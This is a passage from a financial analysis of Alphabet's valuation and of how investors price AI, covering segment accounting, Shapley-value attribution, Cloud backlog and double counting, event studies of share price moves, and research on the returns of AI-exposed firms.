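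The rules also let a company combine businesses that each account for less than 10% of revenue, profit and assets. Other Bets brings in 0.3% of Alphabet's revenue, and its loss equals about 4% of the combined profit of Services and Cloud. Alphabet can therefore include Waymo's results in Other Bets instead of reporting them separately.

Splitting shared costs differently can change a sum-of-the-parts valuation without any change in cash. Suppose Services and Cloud share $10 billion of data-centre costs in a quarter. Cloud would bear $2.4 billion if Alphabet split the costs by revenue, but $5 billion if it split them by usage and Cloud used half the machines. Alphabet's total profit would be the same either way. But with a multiple of 30 for Cloud and 20 for Services, splitting by usage would lower the valuation by about $84 billion, or $7 a share.

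### Why the parts depend on each other

Alphabet manages its data centres and chips centrally and shares them among its businesses, so an improvement in that equipment or in the models can help several businesses at once. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Pichai said that the company had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini models by 78% during 2025. Lower serving costs make AI answers in Search cheaper to produce, let Google give more away in the Gemini app, and raise Cloud's margin on each Gemini request it sells.

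Search helps AI in return. It gives Google a huge audience for new models, a record of what people search for and click on, and a web index that models can use to find current facts. Advertising profit also pays for much of the research and construction. A separate AI company would have to buy or build all of these.

Search and Cloud also compete for chips when computing power is scarce, because a chip rented to a Cloud customer can't be used for Search. Alphabet could raise Cloud's reported profit by giving it more of the available chips, even if those chips would have been worth more to Search in the long run.

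These links make it misleading to change only one multiple. Adding up the businesses separately can make a company look more diversified than it is. If Google's models fell behind, advertising could lose users and Cloud could lose customers. With multiples of 15 for advertising and 20 for Cloud, the total falls to $210 a share, a drop of 26%.

### Four answers for the same company

Even an investor with access to all of Alphabet's accounts would have to decide what "AI's contribution" means. Suppose a company could earn $60 billion a year from search alone or $10 billion from AI alone, but earns $100 billion from the two together. The combination adds $30 billion that neither business would earn alone.

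AI adds $10 billion if it comes first and $40 billion if it joins an existing search business. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that each member of a group should receive its average contribution over every order in which the members could join. Two businesses can join in two orders, so AI's Shapley value is the average of $10 billion and $40 billion, which is $25 billion. Search gets the average of $60 billion and $90 billion, which is $75 billion.

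Shapley values always add up to the total, here $100 billion, unlike the figures from the other methods. The businesses' earnings alone would add up to only $70 billion, which leaves out the $30 billion from combining them. The losses from removing each business add up to $130 billion, because each loss includes that same $30 billion.

The example so far assumes that search would still earn $60 billion without AI. If rivals had AI and this company did not, some users would leave, and search might earn only $30 billion. In that case, AI protects $30 billion of search profit as well as adding $40 billion.

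| AI's contribution | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | AI alone | What would the AI business earn as a separate company? |
| $40bn | 100 − 60 | How much more does the company earn than if nobody had AI? |
| $25bn | Average of 10 and 40 | How could the two businesses divide the joint profit? |
| $70bn | 100 − 30 | What would the company lose if it gave up AI and its rivals kept it? |

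A manager deciding whether to keep investing needs to know how much more the company earns than if it gave up AI, which is $70 billion before subtracting the cost of the investment. A shareholder who wants to know whether the arrival of AI has been good for the company needs to know how much more it earns than in a world without AI, which is $40 billion. One difference can be positive while the other is negative. Suppose competition reduced the company's combined profit from $100 billion to $55 billion. It would still earn $25 billion more than if it gave up AI, so investing could be the right choice. But it would earn $5 billion less than in a world without AI. Google could therefore have good reason to spend heavily on AI even if AI is bad for its shareholders.

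No published account gives the actual Alphabet figures that correspond to the $60 billion and the $30 billion. Estimating them requires judging how AI affects search revenue, and the evidence on that is limited.

### Cloud as a visible AI business

Cloud comes closest to being a separate AI business because outside customers pay for what it sells. In the third quarter its revenue rose 103% and its operating margin widened from about 24% to 36.2%, based on Xinhua's profit figures. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 48 cents of extra profit. Gerut quotes Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, saying investors had worried that the margin had peaked in the second quarter.

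EconoTimes reports that business demand for AI infrastructure and services led Cloud's growth. But Cloud also sells storage, security and office software, and Alphabet does not publish a separate figure for AI. A rough estimate can start from 2023, when Cloud's revenue grew 26%. Had it grown at that rate over the past year, revenue for the quarter would have been about $19 billion, which is $11.6 billion less than the actual figure. That difference is a reasonable first guess at what the AI boom added in a year. It is not Cloud's total AI revenue, because the previous year's sales already included AI, and part of the difference came from acquisitions such as Wiz.

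Some of the revenue is also less likely to recur, because customers who buy TPU systems pay for the hardware once, whereas those who rent chips pay for as long as they use them. Alphabet began recording revenue from its TPU supply agreements in the second quarter and expects to record most of it in 2027. Applying a multiple of 30 to that year's profit would treat these large hardware sales as if they happened every year.

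Google Cloud's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet recorded, nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $460 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*. Part of the increase came from a change in definition, because Alphabet began to include contracts of a year or less that quarter. The backlog excludes contracts that customers can cancel, so it is a better guide to demand than a list of announced deals. By the end of September, Alphabet's total backlog was $567.7 billion, nearly all of it from Cloud.

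### Counting Anthropic's success twice

Some of that backlog comes from companies in which Alphabet owns shares. Rijo identifies a $16.8 billion contract in the third-quarter filing with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. The contract accounts for 3% of the backlog.

Anthropic's share of the backlog is probably much larger. In October 2025 it planned to use up to one million of Google's TPUs. But the backlog note in the second-quarter filing only separates Cloud from the rest of Alphabet, without listing customers, so investors have to guess Anthropic's share. If it were a quarter of the September backlog, Anthropic's contracts would be worth $142 billion, slightly more than Alphabet's portfolio of private stakes in June.

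Counting both Alphabet's stake in Anthropic and Anthropic's contracts with Google Cloud can be valid, because the contracts are money Anthropic will pay Google, while the stake is a claim on what Anthropic has left after paying Google and everyone else. But both depend on the same forecast of how much Anthropic's customers will spend. Alphabet gains from its shares and from Cloud if they spend as much as investors hope, but if they spend less, the stake loses value at the same time as Anthropic struggles to pay for capacity that Google has already built.

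The risk of double counting is greatest when Alphabet supplies the money its customer spends, for example if Alphabet invested $10 billion in an AI company that then spent it on Google Cloud.

| Step | Effect on Alphabet |
|---|---|
| Buys shares in the AI company | Pays $10bn and records shares worth $10bn |
| Supplies $10bn of computing power | Receives $10bn and records about $3.6bn of operating profit |
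| Analyst applies a multiple of 30 to the after-tax profit | Cloud's estimated value rises by about $88bn |

Alphabet has its $10 billion back, minus the cost of supplying the computing power, and owns shares of uncertain value. The $88 billion figure is based on the assumption that the AI company will buy as much every year. That is reasonable if payments from its customers will soon cover these purchases, but not if it needs another investment from Alphabet each time.

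Alphabet has committed up to $20 billion of further funding to a private company, unnamed in its second-quarter filing, if that company meets operating and financial targets by 2030. These conditions give Alphabet some protection, because the money would go to a business that was doing well.

Google owns shares in SpaceX and also pays it to rent data-centre space. These payments add to SpaceX's revenue and may help its share price, but they are a cost to Google and should lower forecasts of Google's profits.

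An investor can guard against double counting by changing the forecasts together. For example, a disappointing few years for AI companies might halve the value of Alphabet's private stakes and lower Cloud's multiple from 30 to 20. The total would fall from $284 a share to $249, with about $5 of the loss coming from the stakes and about $29 from Cloud.

### What research on intangible capital can separate

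Economists can also divide a company's value by its assets instead of its businesses. US accounting rules treat most research and marketing as a cost in the year it happens, so much of what a technology company builds never appears as an asset in its accounts. Ryan Peters and Lucian Taylor, in *Intangible Capital and the Investment-q Relation* (2017), estimate these missing assets from past spending. They add up each year's research spending and subtract the value lost since. They also count 30% of selling, general and administrative costs as investment in the organisation, and assume that this investment loses 20% of its value a year. When they include these assets, a company's investment tracks its market value more closely, which suggests that the estimates reflect real assets.

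The same method gives a rough figure for Alphabet. In the first half of 2026 it spent $35.3 billion on research and development, or about $70 billion a year. If that spending has grown 15% a year and past research loses 15% to 30% of its value annually, the accumulated research is worth about $180 billion to $270 billion. Alphabet's organisation adds roughly $60 billion if organisational costs have grown 10% a year. Intangible assets that Alphabet acquired by buying other companies, including goodwill, add another $67 billion.

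Alphabet's operating businesses were worth about $3.24 trillion in late October, or $10 for every dollar of property and equipment on its books in June. Including the estimated intangible assets lowers this to about $5 per dollar of assets. Unrecorded assets can therefore explain a good part of the gap between Alphabet's accounts and its share price, but most of its market value remains unexplained.

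The rest could come from market power or expected growth. *Rents and Intangible Capital* (Nicolas Crouzet and Janice Eberly, 2023) studies why US companies have invested less than their high market values would suggest. It divides the gap into the value of intangible assets, the excess profits from physical assets, and the excess profits from intangible ones. Profits are "excess" when they exceed the return investors require, which can happen if competition is weak.

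Dividing the value this way requires estimating how long excess profits will last and how fast they will grow. At a 9% discount rate, an excess profit of $20 billion next year is worth $400 billion if it grows 4% a year forever. An excess profit of $28 billion next year that grows 2% a year forever is worth the same. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the share price alone whether investors expect a company to have more market power or faster growth.

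Neither method separates AI from other technology. Alphabet's research total includes Gemini, YouTube, Android phones and Waymo. An AI model may lose its value faster than the research behind a phone system. The same model can be an intangible asset, a source of market power and a reason to expect growth. These methods can show that Alphabet's value is much larger than its recorded assets, but not how much of the difference comes from AI.

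### What Alphabet could disclose

Starting with Alphabet's annual report for 2027, an accounting rule will require the company to give more detail about its expenses, such as how much of its research cost is depreciation and how much is pay. This will give investors a better idea of how much computing power its research uses. But the rule applies to the company's expense categories, so the disclosures will not show how much of the research cost serves Search or Cloud.

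Investors would find it more useful to have separate figures for research on general AI models, for Cloud's revenue from AI services and TPU systems, and for revenue and backlog from companies in which Alphabet holds shares. The last set would show how much of Cloud's demand comes from the same few AI companies that produce Alphabet's investment gains.

Figures for each segment's assets would probably help most, because growth adds value only when new investment earns more than the discount rate. At the third quarter's rate, Cloud earns about $36 billion a year after tax, and Alphabet has roughly $364 billion of property and equipment. Before any charge for AI research, Cloud's return is about 25% if it uses 40% of those assets, but about 12% if it uses 80%. With a 9% discount rate, a 12% return leaves little room for a fall in the price of computing power.

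## What do Alphabet's share price moves on AI news show?

Since early 2023, Alphabet's shares have moved more than 5% in a day several times on AI-related news. Most of these moves were falls that followed evidence of stronger rivals to Google Search, slower growth in search revenue or higher spending. Yet the shares rose far more than the market over the period.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The economist Eugene Fama and three colleagues helped to establish the method with a 1969 study of stock splits. The researcher first measures how the share moved with the market over an earlier period, often several months that end before the news. This gives the share's beta and a constant, *a*, which is its average daily return when the market does not move. Then:

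**Expected return = a + beta × market return**

**Abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

Over a single day, *a* is close to zero. Alphabet's beta is 1.21, so if the market rises 1%, Alphabet is expected to rise about 1.2%. If it rises 5% that day, its abnormal return is about 3.8%.

An abnormal return reflects a change in investors' views of Alphabet's future cash flow or risk only if several conditions hold. The news must be a surprise, because the price already reflects whatever investors expected. Investors must learn of it within the period measured, and no other important news about the company can arrive at the same time. They must also be trading on their view of the business, not selling because they need cash. A longer period captures slow reactions, but also more unrelated news.

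Alphabet's share price also moves on days without major news. If the stock's daily abnormal returns typically have a standard deviation of 1.5%, they will exceed 3% in either direction about once a month by chance. The moves in the table are much larger.

| Trading day | News | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 8, 2023 | Error in an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.3% |
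| May 7, 2025 | Eddy Cue's testimony about Safari searches | −7.3% | +0.4% | −7.8% |
| September 3, 2025 | Remedies ruling in the search case | +9.1% | +0.5% | +8.5% |
| July 23, 2026 | Second-quarter results and higher spending forecast | −7.1% at 10:24 a.m. | – | −5.7% |
| October 29, 2026 | Third-quarter results | −12.6% | about −0.6% | about −12% |
| November 30, 2026 | Praise for a Gemini model, and a rebound in AI shares | +7.4% | +0.7% | +6.6% |

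The July estimate comes from *Alphabet Q2 2026*, an online summary of the results. The other estimates use a beta of 1.21, and using a beta of 1 would change each by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The index figure for October 29 is from shortly before the close and comes from *A potentially historic drop for Alphabet's stock drags US market lower* (Associated Press, 2026).

### Why small revisions cause large moves

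In the constant-growth formula, a share's value is next year's cash divided by r − g, the discount rate minus the growth rate. Suppose r − g is 3% and investors don't change their forecast of next year's cash. If the price falls 10%, r − g has risen to 3% ÷ 0.9, or 3.33%. Lowering their forecast of long-run growth by a third of a percentage point would be enough to cause that fall.

| Fall in price | Cut in growth if r − g was 3% | If it was 4% | If it was 5% |
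|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.23 points | 0.30 points | 0.38 points |
| 10% | 0.33 points | 0.44 points | 0.56 points |
| 12.6% | 0.43 points | 0.58 points | 0.72 points |

Nobody can forecast a company's growth over several decades to within half a percentage point, so revisions of this size are easy to justify. An equal rise in the discount rate would have the same effect on the price, so we can't tell from the price alone which of the two changed. If investors revise their growth forecasts for only the next ten years, the revision has to be larger to move the price as much. In the reverse calculation for Alphabet, October's fall lowered the growth needed to justify the share price from about 12% a year to 10%.

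Investors may also be changing the odds they give to a bad outcome. Suppose a share is worth $100 if search stays strong and $60 if AI assistants take much of its business. With a 10% chance of the bad outcome, the share is worth $96. If investors raise that chance to about 27%, the share falls 7%, even though they still expect search to stay strong.

### Rivals and a court ruling, 2023 to 2025

Google announced Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, on February 6, 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Journalists pointed out the error on February 8, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

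One wrong answer about a telescope has almost no effect on future cash, so investors must have drawn a wider conclusion, perhaps that Google was not ready to compete. They had other reasons to think so, because Microsoft had presented a new Bing search engine with an OpenAI chatbot on February 7, and Google's presentation in Paris on February 8 disappointed some analysts. The measured reaction depends on the days chosen. Alphabet had risen 4.6% on February 7, so it lost only 3.4% over February 7 and 8, but it fell another 4.4% on February 9.

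Cue's testimony in May 2025 is a better test, because few investors can have known what Apple's services chief would say. The S&P 500 rose that day, so the wider market does not explain any of Alphabet's fall. But Cue said both that searches in Safari had fallen and that Apple was considering adding AI search services to the browser. The first suggested that users were already leaving Google, and the second that Apple might make it easier for them to switch. Apple's shares fell about 1%, because either change would reduce what Google pays Apple. Alphabet's shares regained their earlier price within a week, though the whole market rose more than 4% in that time.

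Judge Mehta published his remedies ruling after the market closed on September 2, 2025, so investors first responded to it the next day. Apple rose too, by 3.8%, presumably because the ruling let Google keep paying it to be Safari's default search engine. Alphabet's 8.5% abnormal return understates how much the ruling mattered, because investors had already allowed for some chance of a mild outcome. If they had put that chance at 50%, the difference in Alphabet's value between a mild ruling and a harsh one was about twice the abnormal return.

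Mehta gave competition from AI companies as one reason for restraint, so the competition that threatened Google's search business also helped Google in court. The rise in Alphabet's share price after the ruling therefore does not mean that investors had become more optimistic about AI and search.

### Higher spending in July 2026

*Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $119.8 billion, almost $3 billion more than analysts had forecast, but adjusted earnings of $2.85 a share against a forecast of $2.89. Alphabet also raised its forecast of capital expenditure for the year by $15 billion. The shares were down just over 2% on the evening of the results and 7.1% the next morning, according to The Motley Fool's *15 Billion Reasons Alphabet Shares Are Sinking After Reporting Strong Earnings Growth* (2026).

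The extra $15 billion is too small to explain the fall by itself. Alphabet was worth roughly $4 trillion at the time, so an abnormal fall of 5.7% is about $230 billion, 15 times the increase in spending. Investors probably took the increase as a sign of what Alphabet would spend in later years. Spending an extra $15 billion every year forever, and earning nothing from it, would lower Alphabet's value by $167 billion at a 9% discount rate, or by $300 billion if the extra amount grew 4% a year.

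Analysts' forecasts for those years varied widely. An analyst at Guggenheim Securities expected capital spending of nearly $350 billion in 2027, while the average forecast was $265 billion, according to Webull's *Alphabet AI Bill Steals Spotlight From Blockbuster Q2 Earnings*. The spending explanation is plausible but not certain. *What worried investors about Alphabet* (Axios, 2026) found "no clear takeaway" on what investors had disliked.

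Investors had reacted similarly when Alphabet's capital expenditure was much smaller. In July 2024 the shares closed 5% lower after the company reported quarterly capital expenditure of $13.2 billion. Reuters' *Alphabet falls as margin fears, YouTube slowdown eclipse AI boost* (2024) linked the fall to worries about AI costs and competition for YouTube. The S&P 500 fell 2.3% the same day, so Alphabet's abnormal return was only about −2%.

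### How much Alphabet lost in October 2026

Alphabet's Class A shares fell from $324.89 to $283.82 on October 29, the worst one-day drop in their history, according to Bloomberg's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet's record plunge revives AI fears* (2026). Multiplying the $41.07 fall by 12.23 billion shares gives a loss of $502 billion. Published estimates range from $480 billion to $511 billion, partly because journalists made them at different times of day, according to *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026). Earlier calculations in this report use a price of $285 from one of these estimates, which is about $1 too high but barely affects the results.

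Gerut gives a much lower figure, "more than $280 billion", for a fall of more than 11% in after-hours trading. That would make Alphabet worth about $2.5 trillion before the fall. But multiplying the closing price by the share count gives $3.97 trillion, and 11% of that is about $437 billion. Alphabet's results confirm the share count, since a net profit of $26.17 billion at $2.12 a share implies about 12.3 billion shares.

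The S&P 500 is a poor benchmark for that day because Alphabet is a large part of it. If Alphabet made up 6% of the index, its fall alone would have lowered the index by nearly 0.8%, more than the index's total decline. Four in five companies in the index rose, according to *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (Associated Press, 2026). Compared with the rest of the market, Alphabet's abnormal return was close to −13%.

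### Search, cash or a paper loss?

Journalists and analysts have offered three explanations for the October fall in Alphabet's share price. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, partly blamed the $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's shareholdings, which he called "accounting noise". That loss reduced earnings by 55 cents a share, but the share price fell by $41. Investors could also follow SpaceX's share price every day, so they should have expected much of the loss.

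The second explanation is that Alphabet is using up cash, since its free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. The spending was a reason for concern, but most of it was not news, because Alphabet only confirmed its plan for 2026 and had already told investors in July to expect a significant increase in 2027.

Search revenue grew three percentage points less than forecast, a shortfall of about $1.7 billion in the quarter, or nearly $7 billion a year. If Google keeps 80 cents of each dollar after paying its partners, and its other costs do not change, the shortfall lowers yearly profit after tax by about $4.5 billion. At 20 times profit, that is worth $90 billion, less than a fifth of the market value Alphabet lost. For the search shortfall to explain the whole fall, investors would also have had to lower the multiple they put on advertising profit from 20 to about 16, which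 means expecting slower growth for many years.

Other companies' share prices partly support the search explanation. When Alphabet was down 12.2% during the day, Meta was up 2.7% and Nvidia was down only 0.9%, according to price data published with StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) shares are sliding today* (2026). Fear of a weak advertising market should have hurt Meta, and fear that AI spending was about to collapse should have hurt Nvidia more. The comparison is rough because both companies may have had their own news.

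Search was therefore probably the main cause, but its effect cannot be fully separated from that of spending, because an investor who expects less advertising profit has more reason to worry about how Alphabet will pay for the same spending plan.

### The rise of November 30

Alphabet's shares rose 7.35% on November 30 after the investment bank Jefferies called Gemini 4 Neon one of the best AI models, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Google had already announced the model on November 19 (*Google、Gemini 4 Neonを発表 xhigh設定で総合3位*, AiSeek, 2026), so investors learned only the bank's opinion of it.

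Over the weekend, on November 28, *Alphabet-Aktie* (Nix, 2026) had also reported that Anthropic had committed $121 billion to Alphabet. Some of that may already have been in Google Cloud's backlog, in which case investors learned only who had placed those orders. At about 4:15 a.m. in New York on Monday, Alphabet was up only 1.74%, at $279.74, according to *谷歌-A盘前涨1.74% 连发"王炸"大模型* (金融界, 2026). This suggests that the contract was not the main cause of Monday's rise, although few people trade at that hour.

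Anthropic, which had listed its shares earlier in November, rose 15.9% that Monday. If Alphabet's private stakes, mostly in Anthropic, were still worth the $131 billion recorded in June, a gain of that size would have added at most $21 billion to their value. Alphabet's market value rose by about $247 billion.

Some of the rise was probably a recovery from November's sell-off. Alphabet had fallen as low as $238.05 during the month, according to *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026), and had regained about 15% by the Friday before. *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an index of chip makers was up 3.6% on Monday afternoon. Alphabet's abnormal return was only about 4% when measured against those shares instead of the S&P 500.

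In September, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash and a federal court ruled in its favour on its advertising business. Alphabet was up only 0.34% before trading opened the next morning, according to The Bull's *Alphabet Shares Edge Higher, As New Model Looks To Shift Narrative* (2026). The shares may already have reacted the day before, but this much smaller rise after similar news is another reason not to attribute the whole November rise to praise for a model.

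### Have investors treated AI as a threat or a gain?

Investors mostly treated AI as a threat when the news was about search. They sold Alphabet shares after Cue linked falling searches to AI, and again when search growth disappointed them, even though Cloud revenue had doubled. No share price rise on the six days was clearly a response to AI increasing search revenue.

But these six days stand out because the moves were large, and the period had about 950 other trading days. Together, the six abnormal returns reduced Alphabet's share price by about 17% relative to the market. But from the close on February 7, 2023, to November 30, 2026, the price rose 174%, compared with 76% for the S&P 500. Investors may have received the good news about AI in smaller pieces, such as a steady increase in Cloud orders, that caused no large move on any one day.

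Cloud, SpaceX and ordinary growth in advertising all contributed to the long rise in Alphabet's share price, so the rise doesn't measure AI's effect on search. The most reasonable reading is that investors have worried about search while becoming more optimistic about Alphabet as a whole.

Alphabet's revenue grew from $283 billion in 2022 to $403 billion in 2025, but that does not prove investors were wrong to worry in early 2023. The company could have faced a serious risk even if the worst did not happen. When two pieces of news arrive together, measuring one company's return more precisely does not separate their effects. Researchers can reduce that problem by studying many companies at once, because unrelated news about different firms tends to cancel out in an average.

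## Do investors pay more for firms exposed to AI?

Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, investors had raised the share prices of the US firms whose workers' tasks were most exposed to AI by about 5% relative to the least exposed. Exposed firms have also earned higher returns in later years, but whether this will last is much less certain. The answer also depends on how each study defines "exposed".

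### A high price and a high return

Investors can pay a high price for a share because they expect AI to raise the firm's profits, and still earn an ordinary return. Suppose several firms will each pay $5 a share next year.

| | No growth from AI | Growth from AI | Growth from AI, with more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth for ever | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Return investors require | 9% | 9% | 10% |
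| Share price | $100 | $125 | $100 |
| Next year's cash as a share of the price | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Yearly return to a buyer (cash plus growth) | 9% | 9% | 10% |

In the middle column, existing shareholders gain $25 per share when investors learn that AI will raise the firm's growth. Anyone who buys at $125 earns 9%, the same as a shareholder in a firm without AI. In the last column, buyers earn 10% because the extra risk has lowered the price to $100.

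A jump in price on AI news is therefore evidence that investors pay more for firms exposed to AI. A high return afterwards doesn't show this, because it could be a reward for risk, the result of further good news, or a sign that investors had paid too little.

### Four ways to measure exposure

The firms in the first row of the table come from *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), and those in the last row come from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026).

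| Measure | High exposure | Low or negative exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI could speed up | IBM, Intuit, S&P Global | Starbucks, Walmart, Tesla | The firm may never use AI for those tasks |
| Products that contain or support AI | Nvidia | Firms that sell nothing related to AI | Misses firms that use AI to cut costs |
| Talk about AI on earnings calls | Firms that mention it often | Firms that never mention it | Talking costs almost nothing |
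| How the share price moves with AI use | AppLovin, Expedia, Western Digital | Moderna, Estée Lauder, AMD | Prices and AI use can move together by chance |

These measures can disagree, so a finding based on one may not hold for another. Walmart and Target have few workers whose tasks ChatGPT could speed up, yet retail is the industry whose shares rise most when AI use grows quickly. AMD sells AI chips but has one of the most negative scores in the last row. Borri and colleagues also converted their firm scores into scores for occupations, which had almost no correlation with existing measures of what AI can technically do.

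### Workers' tasks and the release of ChatGPT

Eisfeldt and colleagues built their measure from O*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks performed in 923 occupations. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model give each task one of three scores:

- 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time the task takes (14% of tasks).
- 0.5 if it could do so only with additional software (22%).
- 0 if it could not.

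An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. A firm's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many of its employees work in each. If a quarter of a firm's staff have jobs that score 60% and the rest have jobs that score 20%, the firm scores 30%. The average across 2,518 listed firms was 35%.

The researchers then sorted the firms into five groups by exposure and measured the return from buying the most exposed group and selling the least exposed one short, a bet that the first will do better than the second. This portfolio, which they called "Artificial Minus Human", earned about 0.45% a day between November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 14. The latest revision, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, gives a total return of 5%.

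The result held within industries, without the technology sector, and after the researchers accounted for firms' AI products. Gregor Schubert, one of the researchers, explained in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026) that the gain did not reverse in the following weeks and that the portfolio rose again when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He added that investors would eventually anticipate such releases, so later models should cause smaller jumps.

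Interest rates may explain part of the gain. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled smaller rate rises, and the S&P 500 rose about 3%. Lower rates help firms whose profits lie further in the future, and these may include many firms exposed to AI. Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, an asset manager's summary of the research, reports that the daily gain falls to 0.35% after adjusting for five common patterns in share returns, such as differences between large and small firms. The adjusted gain over the period is still almost 4%.

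If investors were right, exposed firms should have become more profitable. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for these firms and that quarterly profitability improved more than at other firms. Mirova describes a slight link with profitability and a large one with long-term growth forecasts, which means much of the expected benefit had not yet arrived.

Hiring data suggest that investors expected firms to save on labour. After ChatGPT's release, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average had 8% fewer job advertisements, and its hourly wages fell by 0.6% relative to others. Both effects were stronger where AI could do the occupation's core tasks, such as a proofreader's corrections, rather than supplementary ones. The same pattern appeared between occupations within the same firm, which suggests that it was not just a result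 of technology firms cutting back for other reasons in 2023.

These figures end in 2023, which is too early to show whether firms kept the savings. Competitors can use the same AI models and cut their prices, which would pass the benefit to customers. Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that a firm's own data can protect it from this competition, and they found larger share price gains at firms with more data. Schubert said in 2026 that exposed firms were more likely to advertise for AI skills by the end of 2024, but most studies had found only small effects on total employment.

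### Talk on earnings calls

Michele Ca' Zorzi and two colleagues at the European Central Bank used language models to analyse what S&P 500 firms told investors on earnings calls between 2014 and 2023. In *Verba volant, transcripta manent* (2025), they found that a one-percentage-point rise in a firm's exposure to generative AI was associated with a 0.26% higher excess return that quarter. They also compared exposed firms with others before and after ChatGPT's release, and estimated that the release raised exposed firms' share prices by an average of 2.4% a quarter.

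Earnings forecasts rose only modestly. If a firm's share price rises 10% and its forecast profit rises 3%, investors are paying about 7% more for each dollar of that profit. They may expect AI to raise profits beyond the years that analysts forecast, they may require a lower return, or they may be overpaying. Prices and forecasts alone can't show which is true.

Causation could also run the other way, because executives have more reason to talk about AI when investors reward it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* found that 95% of the statements about AI and productivity on earnings calls described productivity as increasing. But some of the talk goes with real spending. The article cites research by Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li showing that firms with a positive view of AI had much higher investment growth by 2025 than other listed firms.

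### When DeepSeek made AI cheaper

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's leading model, cost far less to run, and was free to download. Firms that use AI could now lower their costs and keep sensitive data on their own computers, while firms that sell AI faced a cheap competitor.

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, measured how US share prices responded over six trading days, from January 21 to 28.

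| Group | Abnormal return |
|---|---|
| 733 firms that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 or 2024 | +1.2%, relative to firms that had not |
| AI providers and their hardware suppliers | −4.6% |

The gain was worth about $200 billion. It was larger for firms that were short of money or had more reason to protect their data, which fits the idea that DeepSeek solved those problems. Share prices kept rising over the following month, and analysts raised their forecasts for exposed firms.

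Donald Trump was inaugurated on the day of the release, so other news could have helped the same firms. Zhao repeated the test with firms that had discussed tariffs or the election and found no effect. But the measure of exposure is crude, because a single mention of generative AI over two years was enough to put a firm in the exposed group.

Adopters also gained much less than suppliers lost. Nvidia alone lost about $600 billion in market value on January 27. Investors therefore did more than move value from sellers of AI to its users, and they may have concluded that AI would require fewer chips.

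### Share prices that move with AI use

Borri and colleagues measured firms' exposure to AI using share prices and data on actual AI use. The usage data come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The data cover 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes, from January 2024 to April 2026.

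The researchers combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one number, which they call the AI factor. For each firm they then estimated

**Excess return = a + AI beta × AI factor + market beta × market return + error**

where the excess return is the firm's return minus the interest rate on safe short-term debt. An AI beta above zero means that the share tends to do better than its market beta predicts in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast. The researchers estimated it again every week from the previous 13 weeks, sorted all the firms into five groups, and measured how each group did in the following week.

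The original version of *AI Premium* (2026) found that the group with the highest AI betas earned 64.1 basis points (0.641%) a week more than the group with the lowest. The September revision, which covers 108 weeks, lowered the difference to 60.4 basis points. It falls to 52.6 basis points after adjustment for five common return patterns and for momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well.

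More than half of that adjusted difference came from the firms with the lowest AI betas, which did unusually badly. Avoiding firms that AI might harm was therefore at least as profitable as buying those it might help.

Yale University's press release *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens reveals how the technology is transforming* (2026) explains that exposure here measures what investors expect, not what firms already gain from AI. Even that holds only if the AI factor caused the share price moves. Thirteen weeks of data are few for estimating three numbers per firm, and a company's shares could rise because of a good quarter that happened to coincide with fast growth in AI use.

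### Risk, surprise or a short sample?

A return of 0.6% a week adds up to about 31% a year before compounding. Damodaran's estimate of the premium for holding the whole US market was 3.70% a year at the end of September. A return more than eight times that size is too large to be a believable long-run reward for risk alone.

Investors may not require a reward for the risk of holding exposed shares. Someone whose job is at risk from AI could buy shares that rise as AI spreads, as insurance, and accept a lower return. Borri and colleagues note that earlier researchers studying a different kind of technology shock inferred a negative premium. They suggest that AI may be different, but also that investors may have kept revising their views of which firms AI would help or harm.

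The timing of the returns supports the explanation that good news about AI surprised investors. The researchers list 29 major model releases by leading developers, and in weeks without one, the difference in returns falls to 34.3 basis points. If each release fell in a different week, the release weeks made up 27% of the sample but produced about 58% of the total return. The remaining return does not have to be a reward for risk, because good news about AI also comes from company results, new contracts and growing use.

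Two years is also a short time to measure an average return, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.0% a week. The result depends on the method used, too.

| Version of the test | Weekly difference |
|---|---|
| Larger firms count for more | 0.60% |
| Every firm counts equally | 0.29% |
| Larger firms count for more, allowing for the returns of chip makers | 0.35% |
| Other developed markets, every firm counts equally | 0.10% |
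| Emerging markets, every firm counts equally | 0.05%, not significant |

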